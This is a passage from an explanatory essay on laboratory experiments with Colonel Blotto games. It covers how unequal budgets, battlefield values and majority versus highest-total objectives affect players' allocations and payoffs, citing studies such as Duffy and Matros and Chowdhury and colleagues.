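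If both players overspend on the same box to the same degree, neither gains. When each puts 33 per cent of their budget there, the richer player has 66 tokens against 52.8 and wins the box with probability 5/9, just as in equilibrium. The payoffs change only when one player moves further from the equilibrium allocation than the other.

In these games, the richer player's predicted payoff is 33.3 points and the poorer player's is 26.7. Players' actual choices moved the expected payoffs away from these figures by an average of 0.8 to 1.8 points, depending on the condition. Even if the richer player lost 1.8 points to the poorer player, the richer player would still lead by about 3 points.

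*Allocation of resources in asymmetric competitions* (Avrahami, Kareev and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which a larger budget gave the same advantage when some battlefields were more likely than others to decide the round. Making a field more likely to decide the round has the same effect on expected payoffs as making it more valuable to both players. Average wins were the same as with equally likely fields, and they corresponded to the players' relative strength. Players gave up more fields when the chances were unequal, and with experience they moved towards the choices that won more often.

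Duffy and Matros tested whether people respond to the difference between earning the highest total and winning a majority. Both players had 120 tokens, so the experiment doesn't measure the advantage of a larger budget. The 144 students at the University of Pittsburgh played 20 rounds with each objective under the lottery rule. For half of them, the battlefields were worth 45, 25, 20 and 10 points. A majority requires the largest battlefield and any one of the others, or all three smaller ones. The three smaller battlefields are therefore equally important for winning a majority, despite their different values.

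| Battlefield's value | Highest total, predicted tokens | Highest total, average tokens | Majority, predicted tokens | Majority, average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 54 | 60.1 | 60 | 58.9 |
| 25 | 30 | 31.8 | 20 | 22.7 |
| 20 | 24 | 19.1 | 20 | 19.4 |
| 10 | 12 | 9.0 | 20 | 18.9 |

The students doubled their spending on the smallest battlefield when they needed a majority. But with values of 35, 30, 25 and 10, their spending there fell from 8.0 tokens to 4.3, and to 2.9 in the last five rounds. With those values, players who want a majority should put nothing on the smallest battlefield. When playing for the highest total, students in both groups spent too much on the most valuable battlefield, as the players in the 2021 experiment did. But a player who knew these averages would still have done best with the equilibrium allocation.

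When the higher allocation wins each battlefield and players need a majority, equilibrium can require players to put more than a proportional share of their budget on the largest battlefield. *Majoritarian Blotto contests with asymmetric battlefields* (2016) reports that people did this on average in the treatment with the most unequal battlefields.

### Unequal budgets with different values

Duffy and Matros list several experiments by Rafael Hortala-Vallve and Aniol Llorente-Saguer, one with Rosemarie Nagel as a coauthor, in which each player had their own values for the battlefields. In some, the players could talk to each other or knew each other's values. In all of them, the player who allocated more to a battlefield won it, but none seems to have used unequal budgets.

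The laboratory result closest to a reversal came from the rate at which players exchanged boxes for money. Chowdhury and colleagues wanted both players to earn similar amounts, so they paid richer players a dollar for every eight boxes and poorer players a dollar for every four. Under the lottery rule, the richer player earned about 64 cents a round and the poorer player about 72 cents. But the richer player still won far more boxes, about five a round to the poorer player's three.

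An experiment could use the earlier lottery example, with budgets of 1 and 0.894 and a richer player who cares mostly about one battlefield. The poorer player's predicted lead is only 0.039, so ordinary mistakes could hide it. But the tendency to overspend on the most valuable battlefield might increase the lead. If the richer player put 0.97 of its budget on its favourite battlefield instead of 0.942, and the poorer player kept to its equilibrium allocation, the lead would grow to about 0.070.
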